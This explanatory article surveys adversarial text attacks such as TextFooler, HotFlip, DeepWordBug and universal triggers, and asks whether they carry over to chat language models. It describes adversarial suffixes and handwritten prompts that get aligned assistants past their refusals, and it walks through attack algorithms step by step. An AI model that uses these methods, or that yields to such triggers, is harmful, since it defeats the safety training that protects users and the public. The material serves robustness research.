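# Do adversarial text attacks on classifiers carry over to generative language models?

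## Background: classifiers, text generators and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model behave wrongly. Research on adversarial text began with classifiers, such as spam filters and programs that label film reviews as positive or negative, and with systems that find the answer to a question in a paragraph. Replacing a word or two with near-synonyms can make a classifier return the wrong label, even though a human reader sees no change in meaning. Developers train chat assistants to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker tries to get an answer instead of a refusal. The question is whether attacks developed for the earlier models, or the search methods behind those attacks, also work against chat assistants.

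Adversarial text attacks on classifiers carry over in part to generative language models. Small changes in wording can also mislead a language model when its task is to assign a label. Controlling a chat assistant's free-form answer was harder at first. In June 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues found in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that the best existing text attacks mostly failed against a model with safety training. A month later, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues succeeded by modifying one of the older search methods.

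### Tokens and embeddings

Language models work on tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has about 50,000. Each token can be written as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1 at the token's position in the vocabulary. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. This similarity is usually measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), for instance, allowed an attack to exchange two words only if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.8, as a rough check that the meaning was preserved.

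Everything after the embedding step is arithmetic on continuous numbers. An attacker who can see that arithmetic can compute a gradient, which measures how the output would change if each of those numbers shifted slightly. But the attacker can't enter a slightly shifted embedding as text. Unlike a pixel, which can be made one shade darker, a word can only be replaced with another word, and the effect may be quite different from what the gradient predicted. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, names this discreteness and the need to preserve the text's meaning as main difficulties of attacking text.

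### Two kinds of output

A classifier computes one probability for each label on a fixed list. With $K$ labels and an input text $x$, the label it returns is

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{k \in \{1,\dots,K\}} p(k \mid x),$$

that is, the label with the largest probability. Suppose a review classifier gives 0.55 to "positive" and 0.45 to "negative". A change of wording that moves 0.06 from the first to the second flips the label, and the attacker needs nothing more.

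A generative language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as a candidate for the next token after the text so far. The software around the model picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer $y_1, \dots, y_H$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_H \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

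If the three tokens of a short phrase have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each given the tokens before it, the phrase has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The software may always choose the most likely token, which makes the output repeatable, or it may pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, in which case the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next.

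The two formulas are more similar than they look. Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues (2024) write in their lecture notes, *Text Models*, that predicting the next token "can be seen as a classification task", with the vocabulary as the list of labels. This is the main reason to expect attacks on classifiers to carry over to generative models. At each step, the model chooses from a fixed set of tokens, and the gradient of any token's probability can be computed just as it can in a review classifier. But an answer may take hundreds of steps, and each choice changes the input to the next.

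### How a text generator becomes an assistant

A model that has only learned to predict web text will continue a question as readily as answer it. Developers therefore follow this pre-training with further rounds of post-training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. It had three steps:

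1. Contractors wrote model answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step, instruction tuning, used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt. From rankings on some 33,000 prompts, a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answer people would prefer.
3. The language model wrote fresh answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model's weights towards higher scores.

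The effect was large enough that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Later recipes still train on demonstrations first and preferences second. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning as the standard components. Türkoğlu (2026) explains in *Large Language Models* that direct preference optimization does not use a reward model. It directly raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair, while a fixed reference copy limits how far the model can drift. *Ministral 3* (2026) uses an online variant in which the model writes two candidate answers during training and a reward model ranks them. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) notes that the preferences can concern harmlessness and honesty as well as helpfulness. If the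 preferred answer to a harmful request is a refusal, the model learns to refuse such requests.

The result is an aligned model, which here means only a generative model trained further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. After a harmful request, this training makes the opening words of a refusal very likely and those of a compliant answer very unlikely, but not impossible. Zou and colleagues describe it as an after-the-fact repair of models that can already produce the harmful text. InstructGPT's training prompts came from contractors and from people using OpenAI's service, most of whom presumably wanted a useful reply. Carlini and colleagues stress that such alignment techniques do not specifically account for inputs optimized by a search procedure.

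### What surrounds the user's message

A chat model receives a conversation as one continuous sequence of tokens, produced by a fixed pattern specific to that model, called a chat template. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* shows how the template places control tokens around each message to mark who wrote it. The sequence often starts with a system message, in which the operator sets the assistant's general behaviour. Templates differ even between closely related models. For example, two chat models built from the base model Mistral-7B use different control tokens, and either would perform far worse with the other's.

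In many formats, the template also adds a marker after the user's last message to open the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue writing the user's message. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can also write the first words of the answer, which the model then continues. An ordinary user of a chat service cannot do this. Carlini and colleagues point out that such a user controls the content of their own messages but cannot alter the markers or the earlier conversation. Tokens outside the attacker's control therefore separate even the end of the user's message from the answer. Several older attacks on text generators had assumed that the attacker's words would come immediately before the model's output.

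### Attackers, access and success

NIST defines an adversarial example for a classifier as an input that resembles the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) treats an altered text as valid only if a person would still give the original answer. Without a condition like this, attacking a review classifier would be trivial, since changing "good" to "bad" should change the label. The condition matters much less for chat assistants, because a malicious user has nobody to hide odd wording from. Carlini and colleagues made no effort to keep their inputs meaningful. Many attacks on generative models therefore add a trigger, an often meaningless sequence of tokens, to an otherwise unchanged request. A trigger placed after the request is called a suffix.

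The search for an adversarial example depends heavily on how much the attacker can see. A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients. Ebrahimi and colleagues used one run of the model and one gradient computation to estimate the effect of every possible single-character change, whereas trial and error would need a separate run for each. A black-box attacker sees only outputs. NIST further separates attacks that use the model's probabilities from those that use only its final decision. The second kind gives the attacker much less information, because an unchanged label doesn't show how close the attempt came to changing it.

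A black-box attacker, who cannot inspect the target model, can sometimes make adversarial examples against a surrogate instead, a model the attacker can inspect. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) reports that researchers commonly assume examples made against a surrogate classifier will also fool a target with a similar architecture but different weights.

Results usually come as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the study's definition of success. These definitions vary so much that two rates can rarely be compared without checking what each counts. Ebrahimi and colleagues counted a misclassification only if the classifier made it with at least a given confidence. Carlini and colleagues counted any output that contained a chosen toxic word, including a reply in which the model produced an insult and then said it was joking. The denominator also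 matters. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines the fooling rate as the share of examples that fool the target among those that already fooled the surrogate. If 40 of 100 attempts fool the surrogate and 20 of those 40 also fool the target, the fooling rate is 50%, though only 20% of all attempts fooled both models.

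### Two senses of transfer

"Transfer" has two meanings in this literature. An example transfers when an adversarial text made for one model also works, unchanged, on another. A method transfers when an attack algorithm designed for one kind of model also succeeds in finding new adversarial texts for another kind.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) shows transfer of both adversarial examples and an attack method. The researchers searched for triggers that work on many inputs at once. They attacked two classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, then found that the resulting one-word triggers transferred to a third classifier that had played no part in the search. On pairs where the second sentence did follow, each of the five best words reduced the third model's accuracy from about 91% to roughly 1%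 or less. The researchers also used the same search method to make GPT-2 produce offensive text, replacing only the loss function, the quantity that the search minimizes. GPT-2, however, had no refusal training to overcome.

Evidence that an adversarial example transfers must differ in kind from evidence that an attack method does. Under Gu and colleagues' formal definition, an example transfers if the target model gives a wrong label given that the surrogate did, with both errors measured against the same correct label. This definition requires the two models to share a task. A review classifier and a chat assistant share one if somebody asks the assistant to rate the review. When the assistant's job is to decline a harmful request, the two have no label in common, so mainly the method can carry over from classifiers. According to NIST, some optimization techniques used against generative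 models follow from HotFlip, an attack on classifiers. Examples can again be said to transfer between two chat assistants, with compliance replacing the wrong label.

### From distractor sentences to chat assistants

In July 2017 Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence to the end of paragraphs that reading-comprehension systems had to answer questions about. The average score of sixteen published systems, measured by the overlap between given and correct answers, dropped from 75% to 36%. Human readers lost only 3.4 points when given one randomly chosen distractor per paragraph. When the researchers no longer required the added text to be grammatical and let a search procedure pick any ten words, the average score of four of the systems fell to 7%. These optimized strings of near-nonsense at the end of the input were similar in form to the adversarial suffixes of 2023.

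HotFlip followed in December 2017 and introduced gradients to guide the search. It worked very well on classifiers that read text character by character. On a word-level classifier, with constraints to preserve meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues found only 41 successful examples, 2% of the reviews that the model had classified correctly. Between 2018 and 2020, synonym attacks such as TextFooler and BERT-Attack made word changes far more effective. Wallace and colleagues published their triggers in 2019.

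OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and users soon found ways to get around its refusals with handwritten prompts, for example by posing as researchers who needed samples of forbidden text. Automatic search for prompts that did the same took longer to succeed. Carlini and colleagues reported in June 2023 that their attempts had failed, and Zou and colleagues reported success in July.

Researchers have also continued to develop attacks on classifiers. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), an evolutionary search cut one classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8% by changing about a fifth of the words. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) still distinguishes between attacks that aim to make classifiers misclassify text and attacks that aim to make generative models produce harmful or otherwise forbidden output.

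## How word-substitution attacks fool a classifier

Let $f$ be a classifier and $x$ a text that it labels correctly. The attacker looks for another text $x'$ such that

$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad\text{and}\quad d(x, x') \le \varepsilon,$$

and such that $x'$ means the same as $x$ to a human reader. Here $d$ measures the distance between two texts and $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance allowed. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label $t$, so the first condition becomes $f(x') = t$.

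For images, $d$ can measure how much the pixel values change, but text has no equally natural measure. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) counts edits to single characters. TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), computes an embedding of each whole text and sets a minimum similarity instead of a maximum distance. Neither method measures meaning exactly. For example, "good" is three character edits from "bad", while "superb" is many more from "excellent". An attack program can therefore only approximate the requirement that the meaning stay the same, and the main dispute about these attacks is how well it does so.

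### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler is a black-box attack that relies on the classifier's label and its probability. The algorithm has four steps.

1. **Rank the words.** TextFooler deletes each word $w$ in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label $y$ drops:
$$I(w) = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{\setminus w}),$$
where $x_{\setminus w}$ is the text without $w$. If the deletion alone changes the label, the algorithm adds the rise in the new label's probability to the score. It then removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to break the grammar.
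2. **List possible synonyms.** For the top-ranked word, it collects up to 50 words with the most similar embeddings. Ordinary embeddings would often put antonyms on this list, since "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts. TextFooler uses embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
3. **Filter the list.** Candidates with a different part of speech drop out. The algorithm puts each remaining candidate into the text and keeps it only if the sentence embedding of the altered text stays close enough to that of the original.
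4. **Swap.** If any surviving candidate flips the label, TextFooler chooses the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the probability of the correct label most, and returns to step 2 with the next word in the ranking. If it runs out of words, the attack has failed.

Suppose a classifier calls the review "a warm and funny film with a clumsy ending" positive with a probability of 0.81. All probabilities in this example are invented. Deleting the content words one at a time gives the following scores.

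| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| funny | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| warm | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| ending | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| film | 0.82 | −0.01 |
| clumsy | 0.92 | −0.11 |

TextFooler starts with "funny". Suppose the nearest words are "amusing", "humorous", "laugh" and "peculiar". The part-of-speech filter removes "laugh" and the sentence filter removes "peculiar". The probability falls to 0.70 with "amusing" and 0.60 with "humorous". Neither flips the label, so the algorithm keeps "humorous" and moves on to "warm". Two candidates pass the filters, "cordial" and "tepid", which lower the probability to 0.48 and 0.31. Both flip the label, so TextFooler picks the one with the higher sentence similarity. If that is "cordial", the result is "a cordial and humorous film with a clumsy ending". A person would read this as mild praise, but the classifier labels it negative. The attack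 took 14 queries: one for the original text, nine for the deletions and four for the candidates.

Had the similarity score favoured "tepid", the program would have recorded the same success, although calling a film tepid is a criticism.

### Misspellings instead of synonyms

DeepWordBug, the attack by Gao and colleagues, also scores the words first, but then misspells the highest-scoring ones. One score is the change in the classifier's output when a word is replaced with the placeholder "unknown". Others suit recurrent networks, which read a text in order. They take only the text before the word, or only the text after it, and measure how much the output changes when the word is included. The attack then swaps two neighbouring letters, or substitutes, deletes or inserts one, so that "Artist" becomes "Artsit" or "Artst".

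People easily read past such typos, but a classifier that looks up whole words cannot. Its dictionary often has no more than 50,000 entries, while seven letters can form about eight billion strings, so a random misspelling almost always falls outside the dictionary. The classifier then treats the word as "unknown" and loses the evidence it carried. In the experiments, the attack's success depended heavily on which words were misspelled and little on the kind of typo. With up to 30 character edits per text, misspelling the words ranked most important by the best scoring method removed 68% of a word-level classifier's accuracy on average across eight datasets, compared with 7% for randomly chosen words. A classifier that reads single characters, and so needs no dictionary of words, still lost 48% of its accuracy.

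### HotFlip's gradient estimate

HotFlip is a white-box attack. Let $J(x, y)$ be the classifier's loss, which rises as the probability of the correct label $y$ falls. In one-hot form, replacing token $a$ with token $b$ at position $i$ changes exactly two numbers in the input. The entry for $a$ goes from 1 to 0 and the entry for $b$ from 0 to 1. Ebrahimi and colleagues treat the loss as if it were a straight line near the current text. This first-order approximation gives

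$$J(x_{i:\,a \to b},\, y) - J(x, y) \;\approx\; \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}.$$

One gradient computation gives these derivatives for every token at every position, so the attacker can rank all possible swaps by subtraction. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that at the position of "good" the derivative is −0.2 for "good", 0.1 for "decent" and 0.5 for "terrific". The estimated rise in loss is 0.3 for "decent" and 0.7 for "terrific", so the attacker tries "terrific" first. In terms of embeddings, the same estimate is $(e_b - e_a) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} J$, the dot product of the difference between the two tokens' embeddings and the gradient at that position.

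Because swapping a whole token can make this estimate inaccurate, Ebrahimi and colleagues compute a new gradient after each change. They also use a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising altered texts instead of only the best. For a beam of $b$ texts and $r$ changes, this takes on the order of $br$ runs of the model. Testing every possible change would take about $brL|V|$ runs, where $L$ is the length of the text and $|V|$ is the number of characters in the alphabet.

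The attack made a news classifier that read single characters mislabel 98% of the texts. In a separate test that required the wrong label to have a probability of at least 0.5, the attack changed about 4% of the characters on average. Human annotators labeled the altered texts nearly as accurately as the originals, with median accuracies of 85.7% and 87.5% respectively.

*OutFlip* (2021) applies the same formula to whole words and restricts substitutions by similarity and part of speech. The formula works for any loss that has a gradient, whether or not the model is a classifier, and the 2019 work on universal triggers used it in this more general way.

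### Results on BERT-era classifiers

The strongest classifier Jin and colleagues attacked used BERT, a network Google released in 2018. Like GPT-2, BERT learns from large amounts of unlabelled text, and developers then train it further to assign labels. The researchers ran TextFooler on 1,000 test texts for each task. Accuracy after the attack is the share of these texts that the classifier still labels correctly.

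| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Film reviews, long (IMDB) | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News topics (AG News) | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake-news detection | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

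Older networks did even worse. One convolutional classifier's accuracy on the long film reviews fell from 89.2% to zero after TextFooler changed 3.5% of the words. Training BERT on both adversarial and ordinary examples helped only a little, raising its accuracy under attack on the one-sentence reviews from 11.5% to 18.7%.

Other word-substitution attacks from the same years got similar results. In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) ran four attacks against BERT and measured how often each produced a wrong label while staying within its own limits. On Yelp reviews, TextFooler succeeded in 90% of attempts. PWWS, which takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet, reached 92%, and BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to suggest words that fit the gap, reached 93%. BAE also takes its suggestions from BERT but requires much higher sentence similarity, and it succeeded in only 32%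 of attempts. These figures are for older models with around a hundred million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a current chat assistant.

### Why the search succeeds

A classifier with two labels reduces the whole text to one number, and the label flips when that number crosses 0.5. The attacker can read the number after every edit and keep the edits that move it toward the boundary, so no single edit has to flip the label. In the invented example, "humorous" did not change the label, but the attacker could keep it because it covered two thirds of the distance to the boundary. Any wrong label counts as a success, so any loss of confidence in the right one is progress.

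Jin and colleagues tested how much ranking words by importance contributes to the attack by choosing the words to replace at random, while keeping the share of changed words and the rest of the procedure the same. BERT's accuracy then fell only to 68.3% on one-sentence reviews, compared with 11.5% under the full attack, and to 80.8% on news topics, compared with 12.5%. Most substitutions did not change BERT's classification, so the attack depended on finding the few words whose replacement did.

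A text can also be very close to the classifier's decision boundary. In one of Ebrahimi and colleagues' examples, the classifier labeled a report about the South African township of Soweto as "World" news with 57% confidence. Changing one letter in "mood" made it label the report "Science/Technology" with 95% confidence.

### Transfer between classifiers

TextFooler stops as soon as its target's label flips, so its examples may lie just past that model's decision boundary, which would explain why they transfer poorly. When Jin and colleagues gave other classifiers the IMDB reviews that had fooled one model, those classifiers still labelled 75% to 90% of them correctly. On SNLI, the figure was 49% to 68%. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), a comparison of attack methods, likewise found TextFooler generally the best across its criteria but the worst at transfer. DeepWordBug keeps editing until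 it has used up its budget, and its misspellings become "unknown" in any model with a word dictionary. Its examples reduced the accuracy of other recurrent classifiers from around 90% to between 20% and 50%.

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, studied transfer between 63 classifiers. The models differed in architecture, tokenization (whole words, parts of words or characters), initial embeddings and number of layers. The researchers made adversarial examples with PWWS, which replaces words greedily, and with a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates a population of altered texts. For each pair of models, they took 500 examples that had fooled the first and counted how many also fooled the second.

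Some models are easier to fool than others, whatever the source of the examples. To correct for this, the researchers trained each model twice from different random starting points and measured how often examples that fooled one copy also fooled the other. They then changed one factor at a time and compared the new transfer rate with this base rate. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

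| Factor changed | News, PWWS | Film reviews, PWWS | News, genetic | Film reviews, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | 28.6 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Embeddings | 8.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Capacity | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The order is the same in all four columns, but the gaps almost disappear with the genetic algorithm. The protection a second model gets from being different from the first therefore depends heavily on the attack.

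Attacks also transferred more often from BERT models to LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, than the other way. With PWWS on news texts, examples made against LSTMs fooled BERT and its relatives 19% of the time, while examples made against the BERT family fooled LSTMs 36% of the time. Yuan and colleagues found that the BERT models relied on more of the words in a text, while the other models depended on a few keywords, so changing those keywords affected the BERT models less.

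An attacker can improve transfer by attacking several surrogates at once. Yuan and colleagues averaged the outputs of a small group of models and ran the attack against the average. To choose the group they used a second genetic algorithm, which scored each candidate group $S$ by

$$\text{fitness}(S) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \; \max_{s \in S,\, s \neq t} \; \min_{a \in A} \; r(s, t, a).$$

Here $T$ is the pool of models, $A$ is the set of attacks, and $r(s,t,a)$ is the share of examples made against model $s$ with attack $a$ that also fool model $t$. A group scores well if, for each model in the pool, at least one member produces examples that transfer to it under both attacks. The algorithm merges high-scoring groups, picks new groups from the merged set, and occasionally replaces a member at random. In most cases, its groups produced more transferable examples than the groups a senior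 researcher chose by hand. Enlarging a group beyond six members brought diminishing returns. Some groups beat the base rate, meaning their examples fooled a model more often than examples made against a retrained copy of it.

The researchers then used a group of six models to derive fixed replacement rules, such as replacing "excellent" with "splendid" in a negative review. These rules can be applied without querying the target model. With up to 30% of the words changed, the rules fooled the 63 models on 69.0% of news texts on average, about the same rate as PWWS, which needed about 176 queries per text. On film reviews they reached 87.7%, against 92.0% for PWWS. They worked less well on the BERT family, with rates of 33% on news and 58% on film reviews. Similar rules for SNLI fooled three models not used to derive them 68% to 74% of the time.

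The same swaps work on dozens of models, which suggests that the cause lies in the training data. In the film-review data, "everyday" appeared only in positive reviews and "routine" mostly in negative ones, although WordNet lists them as synonyms. Yuan and colleagues built a second set of rules from such word counts alone, without using a neural network. These rules succeeded on 79.0% of film reviews and 39.6% of news texts. Classifiers trained on the same data evidently learn many of the same associations between words and labels, and an attacker who knows the data can exploit them without seeing the model.

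### Do the substitutes keep the meaning?

Another rule replaces "average" with "mediocre" in positive reviews. "Mediocre" is harsher, so a classifier that rates the review less favourably after the swap may be responding correctly.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked 26,600 word swaps that PWWS had made in news texts. In 20.2% of them, the new word was a synonym for the original word as used in the sentence. In another 75.4%, it was a synonym for a different sense of the word, as if "I highly recommend it" became "I highly urge it". TextFooler draws its substitutes from lists of the nearest words in an embedding space. Among the 30 nearest words, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong one. The test is strict, because it counts only synonyms listed in WordNet and other words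 can also fit a sentence, but it shows that a swap described as a synonym substitution may not preserve the original meaning.

Human ratings of altered texts depend on what the judges are asked. Jin and colleagues asked judges how similar TextFooler's film reviews were to the originals and got an average of 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judges also gave 92% of the altered reviews the same label as the originals. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, argued that people call two long texts similar when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. They asked judges whether the changes preserved the meaning, and TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 out of 5, where 3 meant "not sure" and 4 meant "agree". One example changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

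Morris and colleagues then raised the similarity thresholds to levels at which people agreed, on average, that the meaning was preserved, and added a grammar checker. TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, depending on the dataset. TextFooler's looser limits also explained its apparent advantage over an earlier genetic attack. Under equal limits, the genetic attack succeeded slightly more often, though it needed over 40 times as many queries.

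Hauser and colleagues estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks on BERT did not preserve meaning. They had people rate single substitutions and counted an attack as valid only if every substitution in it was acceptable. For TextFooler, raters accepted 24% of the substitutions shown in context. If an attack makes two independent swaps, the chance that both are acceptable is 0.24 × 0.24, or about 6%, and each further swap lowers it. This standard is strict for long texts, since a review's verdict may still be clear despite one badly chosen word. Hauser and colleagues also found that many attacks stopped working once BERT had been trained on similar random substitutions. On Yelp, this training reduced TextFooler's success rate from 90% to 30%, which suggests that much of its effectiveness came from words that were unusual in their context.

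The decisive test of an attack on a classifier is Jia and Liang's condition that a person would still give the original answer. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied this test in *Adversarial GLUE*, a benchmark usually called AdvGLUE. They started with five tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. The tasks included judging film reviews and deciding whether two questions have the same meaning. They combined 14 attack methods, including TextFooler, BERT-Attack and several ways of rewriting or adding whole sentences, as well as adversarial examples written by people.

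Each automatically altered text then had to fool all three surrogates, which were a BERT model, a RoBERTa model (a close relative of BERT) and a group of RoBERTa models. Word-level attacks could change at most 15% of the words. Five crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test labelled each remaining example. It stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of them chose the original label.

Based on the paper's breakdown of its filtering, crowd workers rejected 53% to 71% of the word-level examples that reached them, depending on the task. They rejected 57% to 78% of TextFooler's examples and 22% to 54% of those from TextBugger, which mainly introduces typos. This fits the idea that misspellings disturb human readers less than doubtful synonyms do. The abstract's figure of around 90% invalid or ambiguous examples overstates the problem because it counts everything the filters removed,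 and most of those examples were removed for failing to fool the other surrogates or for changing too many words. Even the crowd workers' rejection rates may be somewhat high for the attacks in general. An edit that really changes the meaning should change every competent model's answer, so requiring examples to fool all three surrogates may have favoured invalid ones.

The examples that survived the filters were difficult for the models of the time. DeBERTa, the best of those tested, averaged 92.7% on the ordinary GLUE tasks and 60.9% on AdvGLUE. A large version of BERT dropped from 85.8% to 33.7%. On TextFooler's examples alone, DeBERTa scored 65% and BERT 42%. Valid adversarial examples therefore exist and transfer to models that the attacker never used. Wang and colleagues kept only examples that had already fooled three models, so these scores do not show how often an attack finds a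 valid example. No automatic attack produced an example that passed every filter for more than 11% of the texts that a surrogate had originally labelled correctly.

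## The same attacks on language models given tasks with a right answer

A generative language model works as a classifier when its prompt lists the permitted answers. Take a prompt that asks whether a film review is positive or negative and requests a one-word reply. Let $q$ be the instruction, $x$ the review and $v_k$ the word for label $k$. The model's label is then

$$\hat{y}(q,x)=\arg\max_{k}\; p(v_k \mid q, x),$$

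which is the formula for an ordinary classifier, except that the instruction is now part of the input. The review still has a correct label that a human reader can confirm, so the attacker's goal and the measure of success stay as they were.

Language models differ from classifiers in two ways that affect the results below. A language model can reply with something that is not on the list of allowed answers, such as "favourable" or a whole sentence, and researchers have to decide how to score that. The attacker can also alter the instruction as well as the input text.

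### ChatGPT on texts made to fool BERT

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, tested ChatGPT within three months of its release. They used the public part of AdvGLUE, which has 576 texts from five tasks, all aimed at BERT and similar classifiers. They also used 1,200 sentence pairs from ANLI, a collection of pairs that people wrote to fool a model but that other people would still understand. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

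| Task | Random guessing | DeBERTa | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 50.0% | 66.9% | 44.6% | 39.9% |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 50.0% | 39.7% | 55.1% | 18.0% |
| Sentence inference, three labels (MNLI) | 66.7% | 64.5% | 44.6% | 32.2% |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | 50.0% | 46.6% | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Sentence inference, two labels (RTE) | 50.0% | 60.5% | 34.6% | 24.7% |
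| ANLI | 66.7% | 69.3% | 62.9% | 55.3% |

ChatGPT did better than every other model in the study, including text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the same family, but it still misjudged two in five film reviews.

The researchers call these figures attack success rates, and their formula counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the alteration. But the figures match the share of all altered texts that each model got wrong. ChatGPT's 39.9% on film reviews, for example, is 59 out of 148. The figures therefore include mistakes that ChatGPT would also have made on the original texts. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, used a better design for measuring the effect of the alterations because it reported accuracy on both the original and altered texts.

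ChatGPT got about 70% right on average across the five AdvGLUE tasks, without any training on them. Wang, Xu and colleagues, who built the benchmark, had measured 60.9% for a DeBERTa model trained on each task. The DeBERTa in the table did worse because its only task-specific training was in sentence inference. The comparison between ChatGPT's score and the 60.9% is rough because the two figures come from different parts of the benchmark. Examples made against classifiers therefore worked on ChatGPT to some extent, but probably less than on the classifiers of 2021.

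Some of the errors look like real failures. For example, ChatGPT judged that a question about the best things in "Hog Kong" had a different meaning from one about the best thing in Hong Kong. Other errors are debatable. ChatGPT called "i think you 're here for raunchy college humor" a negative review, but the benchmark counts it as positive.

Wang, Hu and colleagues also had ChatGPT translate 30 of the altered texts into Chinese. They found the translations readable and reasonable despite the typos and distractions. A misspelling that changes a classifier's label may affect only a word or two of a translation. ChatGPT scored 26.3 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation, compared with 18.1 for the better of two dedicated translation models.

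### Altering the instruction

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, a benchmark first published as PromptBench, left the reviews and questions alone and altered the instruction. A developer typically writes one instruction and applies it to thousands of texts, so a single bad wording can cause errors on many of them. The attack looks for a change $\delta$, within a set $C$ of permitted changes, that raises the loss over a whole dataset $D$:

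$$\max_{\delta \in C} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \mathcal{L}\big(f(q+\delta,\, x),\, y\big).$$

Universal triggers use the same idea of summing over many inputs. The researchers adapted six existing attacks for this purpose, including TextFooler and DeepWordBug. For a seventh attack, they wrote instructions in six other languages and translated them into English to imitate the phrasing of non-native speakers. In all, they produced 4,788 altered instructions for 13 datasets.

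They measured damage by the performance drop rate, one minus the ratio of the score after the attack to the score before it. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% is a drop rate of 33%. These are the averages over all models and datasets:

| Change to the instruction | Average drop |
|---|---|
| Word substitution, BERT-Attack | 33% |
| Word substitution, TextFooler | 31% |
| Translation from another language | 22% |
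| Typos and similar edits, TextBugger | 21% |
| Typos, DeepWordBug | 17% |
| Random characters added at the end | 12% |
| Irrelevant truisms added at the end | 11% |

The paper's introduction gives 39% for word substitution, which is higher than either average in its results.

The performance drop varied widely between models. Vicuna, an open chat model from early 2023, lost 69% of its performance, Llama 2 lost 51%, and ChatGPT lost 18%. GPT-4 lost only 8%, but the researchers could not afford to attack it directly and reused the instructions they had made against ChatGPT, so that figure measures how well those attacks transfer. For ChatGPT and several other models, the standard deviation was larger than the average drop, which suggests that many altered instructions did little harm and a few did a lot. Adding three solved examples to the prompt reduced the average drop from about 33% to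 21%, perhaps because the examples also show the task and the attack does not alter them.

Altered instructions transferred poorly between models. BERT-Attack altered instructions to attack T5-large, a model with under a billion parameters, and these lowered ChatGPT's performance by 18% on average. Instructions altered to attack ChatGPT lowered T5-large's performance by 5%. Some instructions made against one model improved another's results.

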